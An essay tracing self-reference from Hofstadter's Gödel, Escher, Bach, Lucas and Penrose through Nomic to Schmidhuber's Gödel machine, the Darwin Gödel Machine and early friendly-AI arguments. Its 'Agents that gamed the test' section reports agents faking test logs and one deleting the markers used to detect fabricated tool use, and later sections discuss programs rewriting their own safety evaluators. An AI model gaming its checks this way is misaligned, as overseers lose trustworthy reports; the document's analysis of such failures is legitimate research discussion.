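Chapter XV describes the attempt to repair PA by adding one Gödel sentence after another, which never succeeds because each enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. A dialogue in the book makes the same point about machines. A Tortoise keeps giving a Crab records whose sounds shake the Crab's record player to pieces. The Crab finally buys a machine that scans each record before playing it and, if the vibrations would destroy it, rebuilds itself in a form that can survive them. The Tortoise still wins because the machine rebuilds itself by a fixed procedure, and someone who knows the procedure can look for a record that breaks the form the machine would take in response to it.

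Near the end of the chapter, Hofstadter discusses programs that modify themselves. He grants that they can exist, but a program's ability to modify itself has to be there from the start, so using it doesn't free the program from its rules. However the program twists and turns, he writes, "it is still following the rules inherent in itself", and it can no more escape them than a person can decide to stop obeying the laws of physics.

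Whether a program has left "the system" depends on what "the system" means. Hofstadter describes a chess program that lost every game in a tournament but could recognise a hopeless position and resign. The program could leave the system if that means the activity of making moves in a chess game, but it never left if the system is whatever the programmer told the computer to do. Hofstadter thinks people can also step out of a rut by moving from one part of their thinking to a wider part, but they do not get outside their own brains.

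The escape that matters in practice is the narrower kind, in which a program that reasons in T switches to the stronger system T+1. The program can do this, but its original code makes the switch. If that code contains no good reason to trust T+1, the program has no more grounds for this rewrite than for any other.

### Lucas, Gödel and Penrose on minds and machines

Lucas thought that people could do what these programs cannot. His 1961 paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, presents the argument as a contest. An opponent offers a machine that supposedly equals Lucas's mind. Lucas treats its output as the theorems of a formal system and answers with that system's Gödel sentence. If the opponent adds the sentence to the machine, Lucas constructs the next one. The opponent may even add a device that generates Gödel sentences automatically, but the machine with the device is still a definite machine,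 so Lucas can construct a Gödel sentence for it too.

Lucas foresaw the usual objection, that he would need to know that the machine is consistent. He replied that a machine equal to a mind would have to be consistent, because minds are. He wrote that people do contradict themselves, but they withdraw one of the statements when they notice, while an inconsistent formal system would prove everything. This reply is inadequate because a machine could withdraw statements too, and a willingness to correct contradictions does not show that none remain.

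Hofstadter's main reply to Lucas in chapter XV concerns the ordinals. To continue the contest past the finite stages, someone has to name the stages, and Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene proved that no computable system of names covers every ordinal that a program can describe. Lucas is therefore right that no single program can complete the sequence, but Hofstadter sees no reason to think Lucas could do it either. At some level of complexity, a person would no longer see how to apply Gödel's method, and a machine of that complexity would be that person's equal.

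Hofstadter's reply doesn't quite describe Gödel's method correctly. Given a program that lists a system's axioms, writing down the Gödel sentence is routine, however complicated the system is. But people eventually become unable to tell whether the system is sound. The ordinals matter because someone can read a program that lists axioms without knowing whether it describes the intended sequence, as Turing's trick with the definition of T+ω showed. With this correction, Hofstadter's reply becomes the usual objection.

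Hofstadter also repeats a joke by the philosopher C. H. Whitely, who proposed the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but nobody would conclude that they are all cleverer than Lucas. Lucas's victories over machines have much the same form.

In a later chapter, Hofstadter attacks the step from machine to formal system, and I think this is his better argument. A computer with faultless circuits can print "2 + 2 = 5" if someone programs it to. Likewise, neurons that follow exact physical laws can support a person's false or contradictory beliefs. So even if a machine follows its rules perfectly, the statements it asserts need not form a consistent system, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on what an inconsistent system can produce.

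Gödel concluded less than Lucas did. In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, he argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems of a fairly simple kind that the human mind can never solve. If some machine M listed exactly the mathematical truths that people could ever prove, then the Gödel sentence of M would be true, but neither it nor its negation would be on the list, so people could never settle it. A theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970 shows that this sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular polynomial equation has no solution in whole numbers.

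Gödel leaned towards the first alternative but did not claim to have proved it. He allowed that such a machine M might exist. In that case, he said, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything M produced was true, because that knowledge would let them prove M's Gödel sentence. The limit described in the previous sections therefore applies to mathematicians as well as programs. The weak point of his argument is the phrase "could ever prove". Actual people prove only finitely many theorems, and a machine can list any finite set. The argument therefore concerns an idealised mind that has unlimited time and makes no errors, and it is unclear what such a mind could prove.

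Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, revived Lucas's conclusion in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and proposed that unknown physics in the brain lets people do what no program can. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out the irony that Penrose shared Hofstadter's view that self-reference was fundamental to whether AI could succeed, but concluded that AI would fail.

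In 1994 Penrose added a subtler argument. Suppose I am the machine F. I know that my mathematical reasoning is sound, so if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F together with the statement "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this combined system is true. But the combined system should contain everything I can derive from the supposition, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that I am not F. In a 1995 review, the philosopher David Chalmers, a former student of Hofstadter's, traced the contradiction to the premise that I know my reasoning is sound. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that asserts its own soundness is inconsistent, and Chalmers argued that the premise leads to a contradiction whether or not the reasoner is a machine.

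### Self-reference and self-reproduction

In chapter XVI, Hofstadter argues that self-referring sentences and self-reproducing organisms use the same mechanism. He starts with Quine's sentence: "yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. The same words appear twice, first in quotation marks as an object and then without them as a statement about that object. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, uses its template in both ways, and in Gödel's construction a formula supplies both the statement and the number that goes into it.

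Cells treat DNA in the same two ways. When a cell makes proteins, it reads its DNA as instructions. When it divides, it copies the DNA letter by letter, regardless of what the letters mean. John von Neumann had worked out this design in the late 1940s, for a machine that builds copies of itself from a description. The machine builds a new machine from the description, then copies the description into the new machine without interpreting it. Because of this copying step, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. If something alters the description first, the machine builds a different machine, which passes on the altered description.

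Hofstadter extends the comparison to Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to the statement that it is provable. He calls it an implicit Henkin sentence because it gives no details of its proof. An explicit Henkin sentence also describes a specific list of formulas and states that the list is its proof. Löb's result implies that all implicit Henkin sentences are theorems, but explicit ones can be false. For example, a sentence stating that its proof is the single line 0 = 0 would be false, because that line proves only 0 = 0.

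The biological counterparts are two types of virus. The parts of the tobacco mosaic virus assemble themselves once a cell has made them, so its genes don't need to encode the assembly. Some viruses that infect bacteria also carry genes for proteins that help put the parts together. The comparison is loose, but the logical distinction is the same as the one between Prf and □.

### A game whose moves change its rules

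The final chapter begins with a claim by Arthur Samuel, who wrote a program that learned to play checkers. Samuel argued in 1960 that a machine has no will of its own because all its aims come from its programmer, and that it could have one only if it had programmed itself from nothing. Hofstadter replies that people did not program themselves from nothing either. He adds that a machine does not need a rule telling it to apply its rules, then another rule for that one, and so on, because the lowest rules are built into the hardware, which runs without further rules.

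To show how much can change above that lowest level, Hofstadter invents a version of chess in which a player may change a rule instead of moving a piece. An ordinary knight makes a 1-2 move, which is one square in one direction and two at right angles. A player may use a turn to change either number by one.

Suppose White opens by changing the knight's move to 1-3. Black's knight on b8 can now jump to c5, where it threatens the white pawns on b2 and d2. White could then restore the 1-2 move, after which the knight would threaten nothing. Changing it to 1-4 would be a mistake, because the knight on c5 would then threaten White's queen on d1. Each player has to think about the position and the rules together. But the rule about changing rules does not let either player change a number by two.

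A second set of rules could let the players change that rule too. Hofstadter suggests that they record each set as a position on an extra chessboard, so that one board holds the game, the next its rules, the next the rules for changing those, and so on. The players could make moves on every board except the last, because there is no board above it to supply the rules.

He then merges all the boards into one, so that the arrangement of the pieces is both the position and the rules. For example, the longer part of a knight's move might always be one more than the row number of White's king. The king starts on row 1, so knights move normally at first, but when it steps forward a row, every knight's move gets longer. Moves can now change the rules for later moves, which makes the hierarchy a strange loop.

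The players' agreements to take turns and to read the king's row as a rule about knights still stay fixed, because no move on the board affects them. Hofstadter calls this the inviolate level. The players could let the position change those agreements too, but they would first have to agree on how, and that new agreement would then be the fixed one. He finds the same arrangement in Lisp, a language in which programs can easily rewrite their own code. At the level of Lisp, such a program changes itself, but one level down, the only program running is the interpreter, and only its data changes. In *Drawing Hands*, the inviolate level is Escher, who drew both hands.

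Hofstadter claims that an inviolate level lies below every tangled hierarchy. For a program, this is nearly true by definition. We can put everything that can change, including the rules, into a state s, and let F be the function that turns each state into the next. F does not change. If we want F to change, we can add a description of it to s, but then we need another function U that reads the description and carries it out, and U does not change.

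So the claim shows that a fixed level exists, but not that it preserves anything a designer cares about. An ordinary processor's instruction set stays the same even while a program overwrites all its own code and goals, and because the processor can run practically any program, its fixed rules exclude very little. The fixed rule in the chess example did restrict the game, because it limited each change to one step. What counts as fixed also depends on which changes are being considered. A program that controlled a robot arm could replace its own processor, and then only the laws of physics would stay the same.

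### Nomic

In *Nomic*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1982) published the rules of a playable game in which changing the rules is a move. Hofstadter presented it that June in his Scientific American column, under a headline that described it as a game about "the reflexivity of the law", and reprinted the column in his collection *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Suber was interested in constitutions, many of which contain a clause that sets out how to amend them. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross had argued that such a clause cannot validly authorise a replacement that conflicts with it.

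The game starts with 29 rules. Lee, Dominus and McCaughan (1992), in a guide for an online games group, describe Rule 202 as the basic one. A player proposes a rule change, everyone votes, and a successful change takes effect at once. Under the original rules, the player then throws a die and adds the result to their score, and the first to reach 100 points wins.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are playing. Rule 203 at first requires every vote to be unanimous. Ann proposes that a simple majority should be enough, and all three agree. On the next turn, Ben proposes doubling the points from each throw of the die. Cara votes against, but the proposal passes by two votes to one, and under Rule 204 she gets ten points for opposing a successful proposal. Under the old voting rule, her vote would have defeated the proposal, and Ben would have lost ten points. Ann's proposal is the kind of change that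 worried Ross, since the players voted unanimously for a rule that removes the need for unanimity. But there was no contradiction, because the old rule governed the vote on Ann's proposal and the new rule governed the vote on Ben's.

Players can change even the sixteen rules that Nomic calls immutable, but they must first vote unanimously to make a rule mutable, and can then amend it on a later turn. This applies even to Rule 101, which says that players must obey the rules. In *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Suber recalls a German philosopher who wanted to move Rule 101 out of the game and into a truly immutable shell. Suber replied that the rule is in the game precisely so that players can amend it, and if they do, "they deserve what they get". The division into two kinds of rule only slows change, so that the basis of the game cannot shift radically within a few moves.

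Nomic has no inviolate level on paper, but the players still have to read the rules in some language and count votes in some agreed way, and Hofstadter's claim applies to those conventions. If the players repealed Rule 101, which requires them to obey the rules, they would probably carry on much as before, because someone who was not already following the rules would have no reason to follow Rule 101.

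The fixed level of a human game is less definite than a program's, though. Players can disagree about what a rule means, and the game can break down. Under Rule 213, if nobody can legally continue, the first player unable to complete a turn wins. Hofstadter gives a real example from Watergate, when President Nixon said he would obey only a "definitive" ruling of the Supreme Court. If Nixon had also insisted on deciding what counted as definitive, no written rule could have settled the matter, and the outcome would have depended on how the rest of society reacted. A processor never has to settle disagreements about meaning because it executes whatever instruction comes next, including one that destroys the program.

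### Strange loops, the self and intelligence

The claims so far about formal systems and games are theorems or close to definitions. Hofstadter also had a much bolder thesis about minds. In the introduction to *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he wrote that strange loops involving rules that change themselves are "at the core of intelligence", and in the last chapter he used strange loops to explain the self.

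That explanation starts from symbols, by which Hofstadter means patterns of brain activity that stand for things in the world. One of them stands for the person whose brain it is. He imagines a robot with a symbol for itself that takes part in its choice between left and right. The robot can follow only some of its own thinking, so it cannot tell where its choice came from. He thinks that the feeling of free will comes from this mixture of self-knowledge and ignorance, and that the feeling of being an "I" comes from a loop in which symbols depend on neurons and also influence them.

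Hofstadter draws an analogy with Gödel about explanation. Read as a statement about numbers, G is the claim that no number has a certain complicated property. Nothing about the property suggests why PA cannot prove this, but the explanation takes only a few lines once G is read as a statement about proofs. Hofstadter thought some facts about minds might likewise make sense only at the level of symbols, even though neurons cause everything a mind does. He was careful to write that Gödel's proof suggests this but does not prove it. Even as a suggestion, the analogy is limited. PA itself can carry out the argument about proofs, as the derivation of the second theorem showed, so the higher level makes the result easier to understand without adding any new cause. The logic also doesn't explain why a system that represents itself should have experiences.

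The thesis about intelligence is easier to test. In 1979 Hofstadter predicted that no program made only for chess would beat every human player, because that would take general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue, a computer built for chess, beat the world champion in 1997. Aaronson makes a broader case from language models, which he says now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks with clear enough standards, though nobody needed to build in self-reference. In his view, models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem, just as they can discuss Pokémon, because they learned to talk about everything in their training data. A model does feed each word it produces back into its input, but he regards this as ordinary feedback. He also notes that the famous uses of self-reference in logic prove that something is impossible, and that nobody needs them to build a computer.

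Hofstadter meant to explain both consciousness and intelligence, as the sentence in his introduction shows, although one reader told Aaronson that he meant to explain only consciousness. A better defence, which Aaronson raises, is that Hofstadter never said anyone would have to build strange loops in, so they might have emerged during training. Hofstadter and Aaronson agree on this point, since Gödel's sentence is an example of self-reference that nobody built in. Aaronson doubts that anyone who had not grown up with the book would find the idea useful for understanding language models. Showing that it is useful would require evidence that a model's representation of itself helps it reason about other subjects, not just that the model can talk about itself.

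Hofstadter's view of AI changed quickly. In 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* that GPT-3, an early language model, was clueless, citing its solemn answers to nonsensical questions. A year later he told Amy Jo Kim in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He found it hard to see how deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and took this as a sign that he had been naive.

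Hofstadter told the science writer John Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that all of today's AI frightened him, and compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and accelerates. Around 1993 he had written an essay, "Who will be we, in 2493?", about whether people should count intelligent machines as their descendants. He later changed the title's year to 2093, and was now wondering whether to make it 2033.

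Hofstadter has not given up the thesis about the self. Horgan reports that he wrote *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) because he feared many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had missed its central point. In 2025 Hofstadter still thought the later book explained "quite clearly" what consciousness and the "I" are.

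## The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove a gain

Every self-modifying program has a fixed level in Hofstadter's sense, but an ordinary processor places no limits on changes above that level. It runs whatever code a program writes over itself. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that judges rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected reward. He named the design after Gödel and published a later version as a book chapter in 2007.

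### The parts of the machine

The machine's memory is a string of bits, s. At each time step a fixed function F, which represents the hardware, computes the next s from the current one and the state of the environment. The string contains a clock, the machine's inputs from and outputs to the environment, and the running software p. At the start, p has two parts that share the processor. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, interacts with the environment. A proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of p would be an improvement.

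The designer supplies a utility function u that defines improvement. Schmidhuber's standard choice is the expected sum of rewards from now until the end of the machine's life at time T:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

Here Env is the state of the environment and r(t) is the reward at time t. Other formal goals, such as the reward in the worst case, would also work. u also accounts for the reward the machine could have earned in the time it spends searching.

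To prove anything about u, the searcher needs axioms. The initial software contains six kinds:

- hardware axioms, which describe how each instruction changes the memory;
- reward axioms, for example that the total rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1;
- environment axioms, which limit how inputs can depend on earlier outputs;
- the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability and operations on strings;
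- axioms that give the initial contents of the memory, including p;
- axioms that define u.

The software therefore contains a complete description of itself, which is possible for the same reason that quines are.

The searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference, or recording something the machine has just read in its own memory. Every line is therefore valid, and a finished proof needs no further checking. Recording memory contents lets the machine reason from its observations, including the output of a program it has run, which is sometimes the quickest way to learn that output.

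Shorter techniques get more time. If the programming language has ten instructions, a technique of length 20 gets about 1/10²⁰ of the total time. A technique that needs a thousand steps could then take the search around 10²³ steps, or three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in a limited sense, because this slowdown is a constant factor that does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. Yampolskiy (2015) classes the Gödel machine as a brute-force method that nobody could run in practice, in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*.

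Schmidhuber expected the machine to reduce the constant slowdown by rewriting its own proof searcher. Earlier designs by Marcus Hutter also searched for proofs, but they could never remove the slowdown because their searchers were fixed. A Gödel machine can remove it, but the original searcher must first find the rewrite without any speedup.

### The target theorem and what "globally optimal" means

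A proof technique can also write a candidate program, called switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite. Before running it, the machine must prove the following target theorem for some particular time t₁:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit in memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the machine runs switchprog, and if it is 0, p keeps running. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. When the machine finds a proof with enough time left, it sets the bit to 1 and waits until t₁ has passed. Switchprog can then overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs.

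If p keeps running, it keeps searching, so the utility on the right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. A rewrite that gains a little now but prevents a much larger gain later therefore does not satisfy the inequality. Schmidhuber concludes that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, in the sense that making it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

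This claim is narrower than the phrase suggests, because the comparison is only with what this searcher would go on to do. A far better program that it would never find does not count. Higher utility also does not imply new powers of every kind. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) distinguishes a proof of higher utility from a proof that the new program can solve problems beyond the reach of its resources.

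The assumption of consistency is also too weak. Axioms about the environment can be consistent but false, and the machine can then prove false theorems from them. If the axioms wrongly stated that a certain lever would give rewards forever, the machine might validly prove that it should replace all its software with a routine for pressing that lever, with disastrous results. The optimality claim holds in the real world only if the theorems the machine acts on are true.

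### Two levers

A small example shows what the machine can and cannot prove. Suppose it earns one point for each press of a lever and can press once per step. Its initial software presses on every second step and searches for proofs on the others. Loading new software takes ten steps, during which it cannot press. A proof technique generates a candidate replacement for p, a loop that presses on every step. At time t₁, 1,000 steps remain, and the next one is a search step.

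If the machine switches now, it earns 990 points. If it instead waits k steps and then loads some other program, it earns at most k/2 points while waiting and at most 990 − k afterwards, for a total of at most 990 − k/2. If it never switches, it earns 500. Switching now is therefore best. The proof covers every alternative that the searcher could produce, and it does so without examining any of them, because no program can earn more than one point a step.

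The new software has no proof searcher. Schmidhuber foresaw such cases and wrote that "becoming dumb" is the way to maximise reward in some uninteresting environments.

Now suppose the machine runs forever, its utility is its long-run average reward per step, and it has a second lever that pays two points a press. The first press of this lever starts a computer that searches for a contradiction in the machine's axioms. If the computer finds one, both levers stop paying for good. If the axioms are in fact consistent, a loop that presses the second lever on every step averages two points, while a program that uses only the first lever averages at most one.

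The machine cannot prove that switching to this loop is a gain. If the axioms were inconsistent, the loop would average zero, the lowest average possible. A proof that the loop is better would therefore also show that the axioms are consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem, consistent axioms cannot prove their own consistency. The same argument rules out every other rewrite that would press the second lever, so the machine never presses it.

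The infinite lifetime matters here because a machine with only 1,000 steps left could in principle work out what the computer would do in that time. Rice's theorem says that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial property of what they compute. Schmidhuber similarly considers this irrelevant to a machine that will encounter only a limited number of events in its life. That is reasonable, although the effort of the calculation might outweigh the gain from the rewrite.

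### Missed rewrites and theorems not yet found

Schmidhuber acknowledged that the machine's main limit is that, even with unlimited computing power, it "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". He added that for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem. This did not worry him, because he thought that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either".

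That reply is too quick, because people often adopt improvements on evidence that falls short of proof, and anyone who trusted the machine's axioms would press the second lever. A designer could also add an axiom stating that the original ones are consistent, and the enlarged system would prove that the second lever pays. Schmidhuber lets the machine change its axioms, but his example is adding theorems that already follow from them, which would not help here.

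A different difficulty arises when the new software keeps a proof searcher. The loop in the first example was easy to approve because it would never act on another proof. But Schmidhuber expected that the machine would often keep its searcher and improve it. He suggested that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines is worthwhile, because making the change takes so little time.

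If the time saved goes to pressing levers, the proof is easy. But the main reason to speed up a searcher is to find later rewrites sooner, which is a gain only if those rewrites are good. The new program will accept a rewrite when it finds a proof, so the old program would have to prove in advance that whatever the new one proves about rewrites is true. By Löb's theorem, it cannot in general prove this from the same axioms.

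In a list of common questions, Schmidhuber considers what prevents later self-changes from being destructive. He answers that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking into account all the later changes it leads to. Improving, improving how to improve, and so on therefore collapse into a single level.

If the axioms are true, this answer is correct for every rewrite the machine makes, but it does not show that the machine can find the required proof for any rewrite that keeps a proof searcher. The optimality theorem would hold even for a machine that never rewrote itself, because it guarantees only that any rewrites that do occur are good.

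### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programmers usually judge a change to software by testing it, and several recent systems named after the Gödel machine do the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, even an extra tool that seems sure to help a coding agent may not, depending on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained.

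Their agents are Python programs that use a language model to solve programming tasks. The model stays fixed, and the agents rewrite the code around it, including their tools and the way they organise their work. The search begins with an archive containing one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files. Each round has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
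2. The system uses the logs of the parent's own attempts at the tasks to propose one new feature.
3. The parent adds that feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on a few programming tasks, and gives the most promising agents more.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had gained finer editing tools, and some made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a rule that kept only immediate gains would have discarded them and never produced that agent.

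Zhang and colleagues also ran two simpler versions, and both did worse. In one, the original agent did all the editing. The other kept no archive and always built on the latest working agent. The improvements also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

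These are good results, but scores on the tasks that guide a search can overstate the gain. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to select it, against 30.7% on the full benchmark. The search probably favoured agents that happened to suit those 50 tasks.

The archive makes such errors less harmful because it preserves earlier agents, whereas a Gödel machine overwrites itself, so one bad rewrite could prevent any later ones. The agents cannot change the code that maintains the archive and chooses parents, so this system has a fixed level well above the hardware.

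### Agents that gamed the test

*The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the project, describes agents that cheated. In some cases the language model wrote a fake log of tests that had never run. The log then became part of the model's input, and the agent carried on as if its code had passed.

The researchers set up a separate search of 150 rounds to fix this problem. They had the agent's software add special markers to its logs whenever it used a tool, and the scoring program counted any of these markers in the model's own text as a fabricated tool use. One agent reached 1.67 out of a possible 2 with real improvements. Another was told not to change the markers, but it removed the code that added them, which left the scoring program nothing to detect and gave the agent a perfect 2 after two modifications.

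The team found the trick because the system records every change. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating happened more often when they left the functions visible.

Requiring proof would not have prevented this. Schmidhuber points out that a Gödel machine cannot adopt a bogus utility function with huge rewards, because any change must be a gain under its present utility function. But if that function were the score in this experiment, removing the markers would be a real gain, and the machine might well be able to prove it.

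### Later systems that rely on tests

Schmidhuber co-authored the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), which rates an agent by all its descendants instead of its own score. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this as an approximation to the original Gödel machine. The two are similar because the original's target theorem also values a rewrite by everything it leads to. The new system estimates that value from test results.

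Scores have continued to rise. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that, on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 56.7% and the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) scored 78.3%. The second system used a newer language model, so these figures do not show which search method is better.

Other designs let the agents change more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), both Gödel Agent, which is older than the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the more recent Hyperagents can edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also evolves the evaluators, because agents can exhaust a fixed test or learn to exploit its flaws. A new evaluator takes over only after it passes a check against known correct results. This check does not depend on any evaluator, so the system still needs some standard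 that the agents cannot change.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) try to recover part of the guarantee that is lost when tests replace proofs. Their system separates the search for promising changes from the tests that confirm them, and limits the total risk of error. For example, a designer who accepts a 5% risk could allow 2.5% for the first confirmation test, 1.25% for the second, and so on. These risks never add up to more than 5%, so if each test is valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement stays within that limit, however long the system runs.

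However, later changes need stronger evidence, so the system misses more real improvements. The guarantee also covers only the chosen measure of performance. The agent that removed the markers would have passed, because its score did go up.

### Introspection and the Gödel machine

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang returned to the original design in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (July 2026). They define introspection as a program's capacity to simulate and evaluate its own operation. Their basic program recovers its own source code as a quine does, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version that runs next. They prove that such a program can be equivalent to a Gödel machine, meaning that both make the same rewrites in the same order and respond identically to the same inputs between rewrites.

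The equivalence requires two replacements. A proof checker replaces the evaluation and accepts a rewrite only with a proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem. A proof searcher replaces the modification, using the same axioms and utility function as the Gödel machine. This leaves very little to prove, and the paper calls the conditions for accepting a rewrite "definitionally equal".

The claim of global optimality carries over, and so does the assumption that the axioms are consistent. That assumption is as inadequate here as it was for Schmidhuber. The definition of equivalence also leaves out running time, although the utility of a Gödel machine depends on it. A program that simulates itself before each change could therefore count as equivalent while making the same rewrites far more slowly.

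The equivalence does not extend to systems that accept rewrites on the basis of tests, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also do not apply it to today's language models, which they think show only "quasi-introspection". These models can predict or report some of their own behaviour, but they find no evidence that any model can recover and modify a complete description of itself. They conjecture that self-improvement stalls in systems below some threshold of introspection.

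They also prove that some sequence of modifications can change any part of the basic program (the version without the proof checker), including the evaluator that approves modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it doesn't show that any particular program is likely to do this. Still, a safety rule in the program's code lasts only as long as the evaluator protects it, and the program can rewrite the evaluator. They conclude that only something outside the program, such as hardware it cannot write to, can enforce a rule unconditionally.

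## How early friendly-AI researchers took up the question

Schmidhuber wanted a program that would become as good as possible at earning reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), was more worried about what goals a program would have after rewriting itself many times. His term "friendly AI" means AI that keeps its good aims as it improves itself.

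Yudkowsky is also the clearest link between this work and Hofstadter. He has called *Gödel, Escher, Bach* "the best and most beautiful book ever written by the human species", and wrote that it emphasised the tragedy of death, because so many people had died without reading it. According to a second-hand account, he also said it launched his career in AI and cognitive science. He doesn't say in these remarks which of Hofstadter's ideas he used, but he is more specific in two of his early papers.

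### Hofstadter in the early papers

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a friendly AI as one whose actions, once it can make plans in the real world, should benefit people and not harm them, however far it later improves. His reading list includes Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas*, but only as an introduction to the game theory of altruism, and he adds that a newer book by Matt Ridley has superseded it. He doesn't mention Hofstadter's column in the same collection on Nomic, the game whose moves change its rules, though it is much closer to the problem of a self-modifying AI.

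Yudkowsky took more from Hofstadter in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a theory of how minds work. Much of early AI treated a concept such as "light bulb" as a bare token that got its meaning from links to other tokens. Yudkowsky instead asked what concepts are made of, and credited *Gödel, Escher, Bach* with the most beautiful presentation of that approach. He also borrowed Hofstadter's idea of a "knob", a feature of a mental image that the mind can vary. When Yudkowsky tried to picture a triangular light bulb, he first imagined a glass pyramid and then rounded its sharp edges. He thought creating the knob that runs from sharp to round was more interesting than choosing to turn it.

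The paper is less compatible with Hofstadter's boldest thesis, that strange loops are at the core of intelligence. Yudkowsky blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence and argued that a mind needs many different parts working together.

Yudkowsky's example of self-modification was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that used rules of thumb to improve its rules of thumb, including the ones that did the improving. In an endnote, he dismissed the objection that an intelligence can't modify itself because that would be circular. He replied that a mind consists of many simpler processes and can improve them one at a time. This resembles a strange loop, but Yudkowsky didn't cite Hofstadter for it.

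In 2001, Yudkowsky rejected the idea of making an AI's good aims impossible to rewrite, which a designer who had read Hofstadter might try to do by putting them in the inviolate level. His answer to how to stop a self-modifying AI from changing its goals was "You don't!" He wrote that Gandhi could have chosen to become evil, but Gandhi cared about people and would have seen that the choice would hurt them. Similarly, a friendly AI could give itself unfriendly goals but would regard doing so as an unfriendly act.

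Hofstadter's documented influence is fairly narrow. His account of symbols and analogy shaped Yudkowsky's early theory of the mind, but the technical problem about self-modifying AI came from logicians and from Schmidhuber. When Yudkowsky raised it on a mailing list in 2004, he started from the Gödel machine and theorems by Löb and Tarski, and his replies of 21 and 22 October don't mention Hofstadter.

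### Why small chances of error add up

An AI that wants to keep its good aims could still damage them by mistake. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) again used the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They added the condition that the AI must correctly predict the effects of its own changes. It might need to make a million changes to its code, one after another, without a single catastrophe.

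The argument for using proof has four steps.

1. A self-improving AI may rewrite itself very many times.
2. If a rewrite damages the AI's aims, the new version may have no wish to repair them, so the damage may be permanent.
3. Even a small chance of such a mistake at each rewrite can add up to a large chance overall.
4. Machine-checked proof is the known way to make the chance at each rewrite small enough.

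Suppose each rewrite has a chance p of a catastrophic mistake, and the AI makes n rewrites. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million and n is a million, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. It falls to about 10% if p is one in ten million, and to 1% if p is one in a hundred million. Testing can hardly establish rates this low. To be 95% confident that a rewrite's failure rate is below even one in a million, an engineer would need about three million independent trials without a failure, and as many again for the next rewrite.

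The formula assumes that the mistakes are independent, so that one safe rewrite gives no information about the next. That may well be false. If the only danger were one flaw that affected either every rewrite or none, such as a false axiom, a million rewrites would be no riskier than one.

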